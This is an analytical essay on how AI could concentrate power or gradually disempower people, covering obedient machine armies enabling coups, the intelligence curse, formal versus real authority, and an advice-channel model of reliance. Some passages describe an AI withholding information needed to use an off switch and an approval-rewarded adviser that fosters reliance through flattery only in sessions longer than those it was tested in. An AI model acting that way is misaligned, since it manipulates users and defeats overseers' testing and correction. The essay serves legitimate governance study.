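Whether refusal stops an order usually depends on how many people refuse, and one person is seldom enough. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other officers led the soldiers in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler gives an illegal order to 1,000 agents, and the order succeeds if at least 600 obey. Each human agent obeys with probability 0.55, independently of the others, while machine agents always obey.

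| Machines | Humans | Humans who must obey | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 950 | 550 | 4% |
| 100 | 900 | 500 | 38% |
| 150 | 850 | 450 | 89% |
| 200 | 800 | 400 | 99.8% |

With no machines, about 550 people obey on average, and the number rarely differs from that by more than about 30, so the ruler almost never gets 600. Each machine replaces a person who would have refused 45 percent of the time, so 100 machines raise the average to 595 and 200 raise it to 640. With 200 machines, the remaining 800 people are as likely to refuse as before, but their refusals rarely keep the ruler from getting 600.

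Forethought thinks an army wouldn't have to be fully automated to be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Machines can increase the danger even if they are not perfectly obedient. Suppose the 200 machines all run the same model, which has the same 0.55 chance of obeying as a person. Because they are copies, assume they all obey or all refuse. The order then succeeds about 55 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for 1,000 people who decide separately. The ruler has to get one model to obey instead of 200 people. Using copies could also help his opponents, since the order would almost certainly fail if all 200 machines ran a model that reliably refused such orders.

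### When refusals spread

Real soldiers' decisions depend on one another. Hume observed that a tyrant's power rests partly on what each person presumes others think. Forethought similarly argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Suppose everyone shares a mood, so that each person's chance of obeying is 0.70 half the time and 0.40 the other half. The average is still 0.55. Without machines, the order now succeeds half the time instead of once in a thousand, because people obey together as well as refuse together. Adding 200 machines hardly changes this, since only about 520 agents obey when the mood is against the ruler. With 400 machines, he succeeds almost every time in either mood. A shared mood therefore means that a ruler needs more machines to be almost sure of success,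 but he also has a much better chance without any.

Refusal can also spread from person to person. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this works in riots, and the same reasoning applies to soldiers. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 soldiers, one refuses whatever the others do, another refuses once he has seen one refusal, another after two, and so on up to the last, who waits for 999. All 1,000 refuse. But if a machine that always obeys replaces the soldier who was waiting for ten refusals, the refusals stop at ten and the other 989 soldiers obey.

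No real army is so neatly arranged, and a real mutiny could probably spread despite one gap. But the example shows that machines, besides adding obedient agents, can replace people whose refusal would have encouraged others.

Soldiers may also become less willing to refuse orders if they know that the machines will obey anyway. In the table, 100 machines give the ruler a 38 percent chance. If their presence makes refusal seem slightly more futile and raises each person's chance of obeying from 0.55 to 0.58, the ruler's chance rises to 94 percent. The opposite could happen if the sight of armed machines on the streets made people more angry than frightened.

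### The intelligence curse

A ruler could also stop needing people without anyone planning a coup. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes how this could happen once AI can do most work more cheaply than people can. Governments build schools, hospitals and roads partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Companies train young employees because they will need experienced ones later. If AI did the work, governments and companies would get their income from AI, and spending on people would bring them much less in return, so Drago and Laine expect them to invest in AI instead.

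The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments funded by oil to neglect their citizens. In Tilly's terms, this reverses the bargain over taxes, because a ruler who no longer needs citizens' taxes doesn't have to offer them anything in return.

The argument shows that one important reason for investing in people would weaken, but not that the other reasons would disappear. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, because pensioners vote and because other people care what happens to them. If AI made food, medicine and housing very cheap, even a mildly generous government could keep everyone comfortable.

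Drago and Laine worry that the right to vote may not survive on its own. On a view like Tilly's, governments conceded political rights to people who could strike, pay taxes and fight. It isn't clear how long governments would respect those rights if people could no longer do anything that mattered to the government. No large democracy has existed in which most people's work was unnecessary, so nobody can settle this in advance. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is an encouraging example, but Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

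Competition also weakens the comparison with oil. An AI company that stops improving its systems soon loses its customers to rivals, while an oilfield keeps its value even if its owner does nothing. The owners of AI may therefore have to reinvest their income instead of living idly on it. This probably helps ordinary people less than it seems to, because the money would have to go into chips and power stations, not schools.

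### Is rule by a few a catastrophe?

Most dictatorships in history have ended, and many countries have recovered from them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate severe disruption from permanent disempowerment, which happens only when humanity loses its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't prove permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki are right to ask for evidence of each step, and a coup in one country would be far from a permanent loss for humanity.

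The usual ways out of dictatorship depend heavily on people. Allies desert the ruler, soldiers refuse to shoot, or officials stop working. A ruler with enough obedient machines would be much less vulnerable to these. He would still die, but Forethought suggests that AI systems could keep pursuing his goals afterward. This is speculative, though less so than expecting the same of human followers, who have their own goals and tend to quarrel over the succession.

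Some rulers might govern well, but La Boétie argued that nobody can be sure a master will be kind, since he always has the power to be cruel. People who depend entirely on a ruler's goodwill have lost something even if he never mistreats them.

### Who keeps the machines running?

A ruler with an army of robots would still need chips, electricity, spare parts and people who understand the software. This is a powerful objection at present, as the real tax agency's loss of AI specialists showed. Twenty engineers who can stop a system may have more power over a minister than 10,000 clerks did, because he can't easily replace the engineers.

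Forethought would reply that the objection will no longer apply once AI can do the engineers' work and control robots that do the physical work. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once companies mass-produce them. But it accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

Refusals also differ in how quickly they take effect. A soldier who refuses to fire stops the order immediately, but chip-makers who refuse to deliver have no effect until the existing machines wear out, which may take years. Sharp wrote that a government loses its power when enough people withhold their help for long enough. A ruler who needs people only for maintenance has a long time to pay them, threaten them or find replacements.

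A ruler who depended on engineers instead of soldiers would also have fewer people to watch, and the loyalty of 200 engineers is much easier to buy than that of 200,000 soldiers. Depending on engineers still limits him, but this may mainly benefit the engineers, who could use their position to ask for money instead of elections.

### Rivals with AI

Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same AI, because others could use theirs to resist. In the example with 1,000 agents, the ruler's order succeeded 99.8 percent of the time when 200 machines were loyal to him. That would fall to about 14 percent if someone else, such as a court or a separate military command, controlled another 100 machines that always refused the order.

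However, rivals can check a would-be ruler only if they control something that can stop him. Several companies may sell equally good AI while only one person commands the army's AI. According to the report, an executive or a senior official could exploit such a position even with several leading AI companies.

A ruler's foreign rivals protect their own citizens more than they protect his. A foreign government may deter him from invading, but it has less reason to interfere in how he rules at home, and may prefer to trade with him. Foreign competition may even strengthen his position, because generals who fear that another country will automate its army first are likely to automate their own sooner and with fewer checks.

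## The claim that people lose influence step by step, without anyone deciding it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose most of their influence over companies, ministries, the arts and even friendships, even if no one plots it and no machine rebels. Armies could be automated in a similar way. A general may automate his army because he fears a foreign rival, with no wish to rule anyone. If the rival reasons the same way, both countries end up with armies of machines, though both generals may have preferred to keep their soldiers.

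They published the argument in January 2025, and a later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well overall.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
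3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for important roles, in part because it pursues the aims it is given more ruthlessly, and this would make the systems serve people even less.
5. If one system stops serving people, others are more likely to follow, as when rich companies influence a government.
6. People could therefore lose influence over all these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

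The first claim is only that people have on balance become more numerous, richer and longer-lived, so it is consistent with wars and pollution. The third claim is the most open to dispute, and it depends on how people influence institutions now.

### Why votes may not be enough

People have explicit influence when they use a channel meant for it, such as an election or a shop. They also have implicit influence because institutions can't run without them. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still needs them alive, fed and trained. A ministry will struggle to carry out a policy that its own staff would find unbearable to live under.

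Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more, because the explicit kind depends on it. Most people can buy things only because someone pays them to work. Governments have respected votes partly because they needed taxes and soldiers, as Tilly and Levi described. If institutions no longer needed people, elections and shops could carry on as before, but people would have much less to bargain with.

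The same reasoning applies to culture. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, is mostly critical of the wider argument but accepts this part. Until now, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to lose out to others, which kept cultures within limits that people could survive. Those limits would disappear if machines did the work.

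But implicit influence protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them. Slave owners needed their slaves' work and still treated them terribly. The third claim is therefore most convincing for countries where workers are already free to strike, resign or complain.

### From one company's decision to a weaker vote

People might start to lose influence before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of AI users, predicts that people will compete first with other people who work with AI, and only later with AI agents that work alone.

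Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices by a tenth. Its rivals can do the same or lose customers. None of them feels disempowered, because their profits are rising. A few years later, one company's directors dislike the strategy their AI recommends and choose a different one. The AI's strategy was better for business, so the share price falls, and the directors don't overrule the AI again.

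The staff who used to handle claims now pay less tax. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government used to raise 80 of every 100 dollars from wages and workers' spending and 20 from company profits. After many industries have automated, it raises 8 dollars from workers and 192 from profits. The government has twice as much money and could spend twice as much on its citizens. But if all the workers refused to pay, it would lose 4 percent of its revenue instead of 80 percent.

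Then electricity runs short, and the government must choose between households and the data centres that pay for nearly everything. It may well choose households, particularly before an election. But the AI companies can afford better lobbyists and credibly threaten to move abroad. If they win, the next law will probably make automation easier still, and workers will have even less influence over the one after that. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" describes much the same loss of interest in citizens.

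The AI systems in this example follow their instructions. They pursue targets such as lower costs, a higher share price or more votes, which are only rough substitutes for what people want. But the chain depends on wages falling a long way, and economists' models differ on whether they would.

### What people could lose

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people control a shrinking share of the economy and of decisions but may live better than ever. In the absolute case, they can no longer reliably meet their own basic needs.

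The philosopher Adam Bales makes a finer distinction. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three kinds of loss:

- *Domination* means that somebody or something has illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build a good life for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
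- *Disenfranchisement* means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In the tax office example, a minister who can have any opponent audited at will dominates the taxpayers, at least potentially, even if he never orders an audit. If the system wrongly freezes a family's bank account and nobody can unfreeze it, the family is on the way to incapacitation. If AI systems end up writing the tax law, running the economy and advising everyone who votes on that law, the minister is disenfranchised along with everyone else.

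The three kinds of loss can occur separately. Bales imagines a future in which people keep the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. People would be neither dominated nor incapacitated, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Relative disempowerment could look like this on a smaller scale.

Bales mainly discusses AI systems that seize power, and he finds that the most radical losses require very strong assumptions, such as AI with goals of almost unlimited scope. He notes that many systems with narrow goals might together cause incapacitation or disenfranchisement without any of them aiming at it, but he leaves that possibility for another paper. That possibility matters most here. It need not involve domination, since there may be no one in charge, so someone looking for a machine that gives people orders could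 miss it.

### What this does to the tool argument

The tool argument's third step, that people and their institutions decide how to use AI, can mean either that someone decided on each use of AI or that people jointly decide how much of society will run on AI. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can accept the first meaning. In the insurance example, a board approved every purchase and a legislature passed every law. But the fourth step, that the outcomes are human choices, covers the overall result only if the third step is true in the second sense, and nobody chose the overall result.

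It is a fallacy of composition to infer that people chose an outcome because each of them chose the actions that led to it. A traffic jam, for example, results from each driver's decision to drive, though no driver chose the jam. An instrumentalist can fairly say that this is nothing new, and that a city can reduce traffic by charging drivers to enter the centre. On this view, gradual disempowerment looks like an ordinary collective action problem, in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off.

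Imagine 100 companies that each pay their workers $15 million a year and could replace them with AI for $5 million. The workers spend all their wages, spread evenly over the 100 companies, while the AI suppliers spend their income on chips. If one company automates, it saves $10 million and loses only $150,000 in sales, because its former workers bought most of their goods elsewhere. If all of them automate, each saves $10 million but loses $15 million in sales. Assuming lost sales come straight out of profit, every company is $5 million worse off, even though automating was the more profitable choice for each of them.

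Governments usually solve this kind of problem by changing the incentives, in this case with a tax of more than $10 million on each company that automates. Fishing quotas work in a similar way, and a legislature can still set one late because overfishing doesn't weaken the legislature. Gradual disempowerment may be different because it weakens the institutions that would have to solve it. Suppose the legislature can pass the tax only while most companies still employ people, because after that the automated companies have too much influence. The country could then solve its problem only until the fiftieth company automates, and that deadline would pass without anyone noticing.

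Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on where such thresholds lie. Little is known about them so far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even in military AI the idea still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, and that people may not detect the loss of control until they have given up their authority.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that individually reasonable decisions can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what AI does, and that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. But by their definition, crossing a threshold would be permanent disempowerment only if there were no realistic way back, and the insurance example doesn't come close to meeting that condition.

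### A scenario with no brakes

The most detailed criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them watch their influence disappear and hardly react, which is not how societies have behaved. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

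He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls its economy, so both may limit the damage in ways that the United States doesn't. He thinks many different paths, some of which would involve serious conflict, are more likely than a single worldwide decline.

This is a gap in the argument, but Jedlička's examples are mixed evidence. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed scripts, and a strike works only for people whose work somebody needs. The machine-breakers didn't rely on being needed, but the British government sent troops against them, and Jedlička says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The effect of differences between countries is also uncertain. A cautious country might show others that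 they can be cautious without falling behind, or it might fall behind and give up its caution.

He answers the problem of timing with the "social singularity" of his title, a point at which people react so strongly to the *expectation* of very powerful AI that they change its course before it arrives. If he is right, they would act while they could still strike. But he also expects AI to create a bloc of people who depend on it for their livelihoods and would defend it. He doesn't rule out disempowerment, and he warns that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades.

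Simulations have not settled whether safeguards would stop people from losing influence. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) reports a simulation in which ordinary safeguards delay the loss by about a decade but never prevent it. This result follows largely from the model's assumptions.

### Could people simply own the AI?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI did all the work, human wages would vanish, but the profits would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that *all* humans losing power, even with the technical problem of alignment solved,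 is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against relying on ownership in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). His main evidence is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, and was well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. One or two centuries later, the aristocracy was a minor force at best, even in countries that had no violent revolution. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes the same comparison in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, and adds that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

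Millidge gives several reasons for this decline. The new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. They had been able to charge farmers nearly all they could afford, because everyone knew what a field would yield, but they couldn't judge what a factory on the same land would earn. Newcomers therefore kept part of the gains and reinvested it.

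Even small losses add up. Suppose the economy doubles in each period and the original owners lose 10 percent of their wealth to newcomers each time. After ten periods the economy is 1,024 times as large, and the original owners hold 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of it. They are still 357 times as rich as when they started. After 30 periods they hold about 4 percent. Millidge accepts that people could live in extraordinary abundance while their share shrinks towards zero. The shrinking share would become dangerous if people needed something they couldn't make more of, such as land or energy in the short run, because the other owners could outbid them.

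But the aristocrats lost their share to industrialists and workers, who were also people. Humanity as a whole can lose its share only if AI systems own property for themselves. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to allow this, since a person can let an AI invest freely and still own the proceeds. Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI that is independent of human wishes, though he thinks it might arise by mistake, through malice or as companies gradually allow more autonomy. A law against AI owning property would therefore seem to prevent most of the loss.

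His argument about managers doesn't depend on who owns the company. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because the managers know far more about the business and care more about each decision. If the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any shareholder could follow, people might keep every share and the income from it and still be unable to direct the company.

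It also matters which people own the AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that the best returns increasingly go to private investors. A sultan, for example, can invest in AI start-ups that are closed to an ordinary American's retirement account. The paper argues that unless the rich become unusually generous, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, which they would be legally required to keep invested while living on the returns. People would have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year, though a later government could still repeal the law.

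### Advisers who tell the truth

Davidson also asks why the most powerful people would let themselves lose influence. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and if alignment works, their leaders will have AI advisers that honestly warn them about where they are heading. Because these leaders deal with one another repeatedly, they have good reason to cooperate.

A contributor to the online discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that good advisers would be enough. If rival states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the cleverest diplomats might race to commit first, and the weaker states might refuse a complicated deal because they feared losing power under it later. The contributor also imagines monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have sincere human advocates. Presumably these advocates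 can do little for clients who can't follow the negotiations and have nothing to offer.

Davidson offers further reasons why advisers might fail. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and governments may prefer AI that justifies what they are already doing, so companies may sell little else. One country's AI can't check that another country's AI will keep a promise without examining its code and training data, which the other country will refuse to show. He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks this might well carry over to other subjects.

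He also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and he suggests that insisting on human control could one day resemble letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A well-meaning AI might run a health service better than any minister. But parents' authority over a ten-year-old is acceptable partly because the child will grow up and take over. People who handed their decisions to AI would not regain control by default, so they would need some way to take it back.

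### Has regulation stopped anything like this?

Because the process is gradual, Davidson expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond then. This has happened before. No one who bought a spray can in the 1970s decided to damage the ozone layer, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals, that substitutes were available and that scientists could measure the damage. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels as a danger that became clear only after societies had come to depend on them. Governments have known about that danger for decades and have done much less about it.

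A British law of 1847 is a closer comparison, because it dealt with competition between employers. It limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours. A mill owner who shortened the day alone would have risked losing business, so Parliament shortened it for all of them. Hardly any of the workers could vote, which suggests that people with little formal power can still get protection. But the mills couldn't run without these workers, so the case doesn't show what would happen to people no one needed.

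Jedlička thinks societies have so far often corrected themselves in time, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who survived it. AI also differs in kind from earlier cases such as the loom, because a government that regulates AI may well rely on it to draft the rules, inspect the companies and report whether the policy is working.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight by law, and taxing income from AI progressively, but don't claim that anyone has a workable plan. Millidge also favours rules that keep a human in the loop, or at least let people audit the systems.

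Experts in each field can assume that the solution lies in another. Economists may expect governments to redistribute the gains, political scientists may expect voters to insist on it, and those who study voters may trust the economy to keep voters independent. A commenter on Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares this to the bystander effect, in which nobody helps because everyone thinks someone else will. Rules on human oversight are especially easy to postpone, because they cost money immediately and seem unnecessary while the system works well. But an insurer that waits ten years to bring back human reviewers may find nobody left who knows how to assess a claim.

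## Does a person whose AI obeys remain in control?

An insurer with nobody left who can assess a claim may still own a system that settles claims exactly as the directors instruct. Real AI systems sometimes depart from their instructions, as the July test showed, but assuming that they all obey this well makes it easier to see what else a person needs to be in control.

Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, name four conditions:

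- *Setting and resetting goals*: a person has to be able to choose goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- *A working control loop*: the person, or a system acting for them, has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, over and over.
- *Requisite variety*: the system needs a response to whatever is likely to get in its way. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year.
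- *Aligned subsystems*: the parts that do the work need goals that serve the person's own. A delivery company needn't care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it does care whether he wants to arrive on time.

Obedience helps mainly with alignment, but doesn't guarantee it, because an instruction may poorly express what the person wants. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an automated risk score, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The software hadn't disobeyed its instructions, but the ministers surely didn't want that result.

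In the finance minister's automated tax office, the loop is weakest at its first step, sensing, because nearly everything the minister knows about the office comes from the system he is trying to direct. Chin and colleagues add, following the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they want to influence. The minister has only a summary of how the country pays its taxes, though the system may have an excellent model of it.

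He may also lack variety. If taxpayers' AI systems invent a new way to hide income every day, and the minister approves new audit rules once a month, he will be about 30 schemes behind by the time he approves each new set. He could let his own AI change the rules by itself, but then he would have less say over what it does. Chin and colleagues think the restrictions that keep a subordinate in line often also reduce what the subordinate can cope with.

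They also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. The minister can order a shutdown at any time. But he probably won't if it would stop refunds to millions of people and no clerks remain to pay them by hand.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points to agents that keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. An agent that the minister launched in March to pursue one kind of tax scheme may still be pursuing it in November, after the law has changed. Microsoft AI's code of conduct forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. This rule lets people reset an agent's goals, but someone still has to remember that the old instructions exist.

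A person can remain in control without supervising every detail. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with the help of a dog, without directing each sheep. They also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who describes a "control paradox" in which giving up control of small things can increase control over large ones. Skilled employees, for instance, often solve hard problems better if their managers leave them alone. So a minister who knows less about individual tax returns may still control tax policy, provided he can choose it and find out whether it is working.

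### The right to decide and the ability to decide

A minister who signs every policy can still have little influence over what the policies are. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective influence over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, some of which would be disastrous. If the superior learns enough, he chooses the project he likes best. Otherwise, he would be foolish to guess, so he accepts whatever the subordinate recommends. He could overrule the subordinate at any time, but he has no grounds for doing so.

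The table applies this to the minister, using invented numbers. His favourite option is always worth 10 to him, and a decision that nobody knows enough to make is worth 0.

| | Human staff | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minister knows enough to choose | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that the staff or system has a recommendation | 80% | 100% |
| Share of decisions that follow a recommendation | 40% | 95% |
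| Value to the minister of the recommended option | 6 | 9 |
| Average value per decision | 7.4 | 9.05 |

The minister gives up most of his real authority and gets better results, so it is easy to see why he would agree. But suppose his priorities change and he doesn't fully explain this to the system, so its recommendations are now worth only 4 to him. The average falls to 4.3, far below what his human staff achieved. Since he looks closely at only one decision in 20, he may take a long time to find out why.

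Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. AI could add to both by giving people more decisions to make and less time to make them. Aghion and Tirole also found that real authority encourages a subordinate to show initiative, which gives a boss a reason to share authority. This reason matters less with AI. An official may stop making proposals if the minister keeps rejecting them, but software will prepare the next one just as thoroughly.

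The problem becomes harder to see when an AI prepares every option. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep final approval. Suppose there are 40 possible reforms of the tax code and the system shows the minister three. If he would have ranked those three 21st, 30th and 38th, he will freely choose the 21st and may feel that the decision was fully his.

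Senior officials have long left things off the lists they give ministers, sometimes on purpose. A minister could protect himself by asking another department, or an old friend in the party, what the list left out. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole studied a more organised version of this defence, in which advocates for opposing causes each present selective information and the losing side can appeal. The minister could also ask a second AI system to challenge the first one's list. This would help most if the two systems came from different suppliers, since copies of one model would tend to leave out the same things.

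An off switch has the same limitation as a signature. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the two kinds of authority to AI and notes that a robot may have an incentive to withhold the information a person needs to use the switch sensibly. An obedient system would report whatever it was ordered to. But the minister would have to know what to ask for, or order it to report anything he would want to know, which again leaves the system to judge what that is.

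*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an AI agent with no ambition of its own as a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, the actions open to it and the data it relies on. So when a minister leaves most decisions to such an agent, some of his real authority may pass to the engineers who configured it, whether or not they wanted that authority. This is a more natural description than saying that software without ambitions holds the authority itself.

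### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to keep AI a tool, argued in his 2025 paper *Control Inversion* that very capable AI would absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. He thinks people would lose any contest with such systems. He also argues that even if the systems were perfectly aligned and there were no contest, people would lose control because they would be too slow and understand too little to direct them.

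He illustrates this with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's speed. One working week for her is 50 for the company, or about a year. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through almost 17 days. In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes how her well-meaning staff, who can't stop work for weeks whenever they need a signature, would develop procedures that bypass her. They would gradually transfer her authority to themselves so that the company could run in real time. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

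The factor of 50 falls within the range given in Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes powerful AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although it may have to wait for the physical world or other software. A court hearing, for instance, will take as long as it does now if people still conduct it.

However, the heads of large organisations have never been able to follow everything their staff do. For each hour the minister worked, his 10,000 clerks worked 10,000 hours, a ratio far above 50 to one. MIT Sloan describes hierarchies as a response to this problem. One person couldn't manage a thousand others, so organisations pass information up a chain of command that summarises it. This is often so slow that the market has moved by the time a decision comes back down. Companies have survived this, and nobody concludes that every chief executive is a figurehead.

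A company's board of directors is a closer comparison. A board that meets five days a year is present on one fiftieth of the company's 250 working days. Boards can still set broad goals and dismiss executives, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) cites research showing that they can't fully control, monitor and oversee a company all at once. Some boards have discovered a fraud only when the company was about to collapse.

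Boards also have help that the slow chief executive lacks, from external auditors, regulators and journalists who think about as fast as the managers they are checking. An auditor who needed 50 weeks to read one week's accounts would be of little use. The chief executive could use fast AI auditors instead, but she couldn't follow their work either. She would have to judge them by whether independent systems agreed and whether their past warnings had proved correct, which is roughly how most people judge a doctor.

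So the analogy is most convincing for goals whose success the person can't observe. A patient can tell that a pain has gone without understanding the drug, and the minister can see whether revenue has risen. But he can't easily see whether the system is treating one taxpayer in 10,000 unfairly, and he would need somebody who could check its decisions fast enough to find out.

The story also assumes that the staff may act without the chief executive, but she could forbid it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which mandatory authorisation slowed the most intelligent agents disproportionately, because they otherwise wasted so little time. For example, suppose a project needs 50 hours of human work, or one hour of work by an AI that is 50 times as fast. If it also needs ten approvals that each take an hour,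 the human team needs 60 hours and the AI needs 11, so the AI is only about five and a half times as fast.

By the same numbers, approvals take up 17 percent of the human team's time but 91 percent of the AI's, so they might not last. Anyone who wants the project finished sooner will look at the approvals first, and a competitor that abolishes them can finish in an hour.

Aguirre also asks the reader to imagine being a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern. The fern has left detailed notes and can answer one question a week, so the AI has to make many judgement calls. The comparison underrates people, who can explain what they want and change their minds. But it shows that someone can be well looked after without being in control, just as a devoted gardener can keep a fern healthy for decades without the fern deciding anything.

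### An adviser that can only talk

People could try to keep control by limiting AI to giving advice, as Karnofsky hoped in 2012. Oberman (2026) examines this idea with a mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. He accepts that anyone is free to ignore a single piece of advice, but a person who receives advice for years may gradually stop ignoring it.

In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

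next state ~ (1 − ε) × own behaviour + ε × advised behaviour

The weight ε then changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) makes reliance grow more slowly as less independence is left. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. They are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

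Suppose the driver begins with ε = 0.10, and that η = 0.20 and δ = 0.05. After one round, ε is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.275. After two rounds, it is 0.95 × 0.275 + 0.20 × 0.725 = 0.406. Suppose also that her own route is worth 10 points to her, the assistant's best route 12, and the worst route it could recommend 0.

| Round | ε | Average value if the advice is good | Value she can guarantee |
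|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

Her trips keep getting better, but the value she can be sure of no matter what the assistant recommends falls by almost half. With these numbers, ε would eventually settle at 0.8. If the assistant stopped building reliance after the third round, ε would take 32 rounds to fall back to its starting value.

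Oberman measures a person's power by the guaranteed value. He counts what the adviser *could* do, even if it never does it, which fits the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will. An instrumentalist might reply that an obedient assistant will never recommend the worst route. But the assistant may obey the company that runs it, not the driver, and the company can change the assistant's instructions, for example to send her past a shop that pays for customers.

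The adviser can encourage reliance without any sinister aim. Oberman considers one that is rewarded for approval in each round. Building reliance lowers approval at first but raises it later by more. In his worked example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering message in the first round loses the adviser 1 point and gains it 0.07 points in every later round. The gains total 0.98 points in a 15-round session, which is less than the loss, and 1.05 points in a 16-round session, which is more. A developer could therefore test the adviser in short sessions, find nothing wrong, and then give it a long memory, which could lead it to start building reliance.

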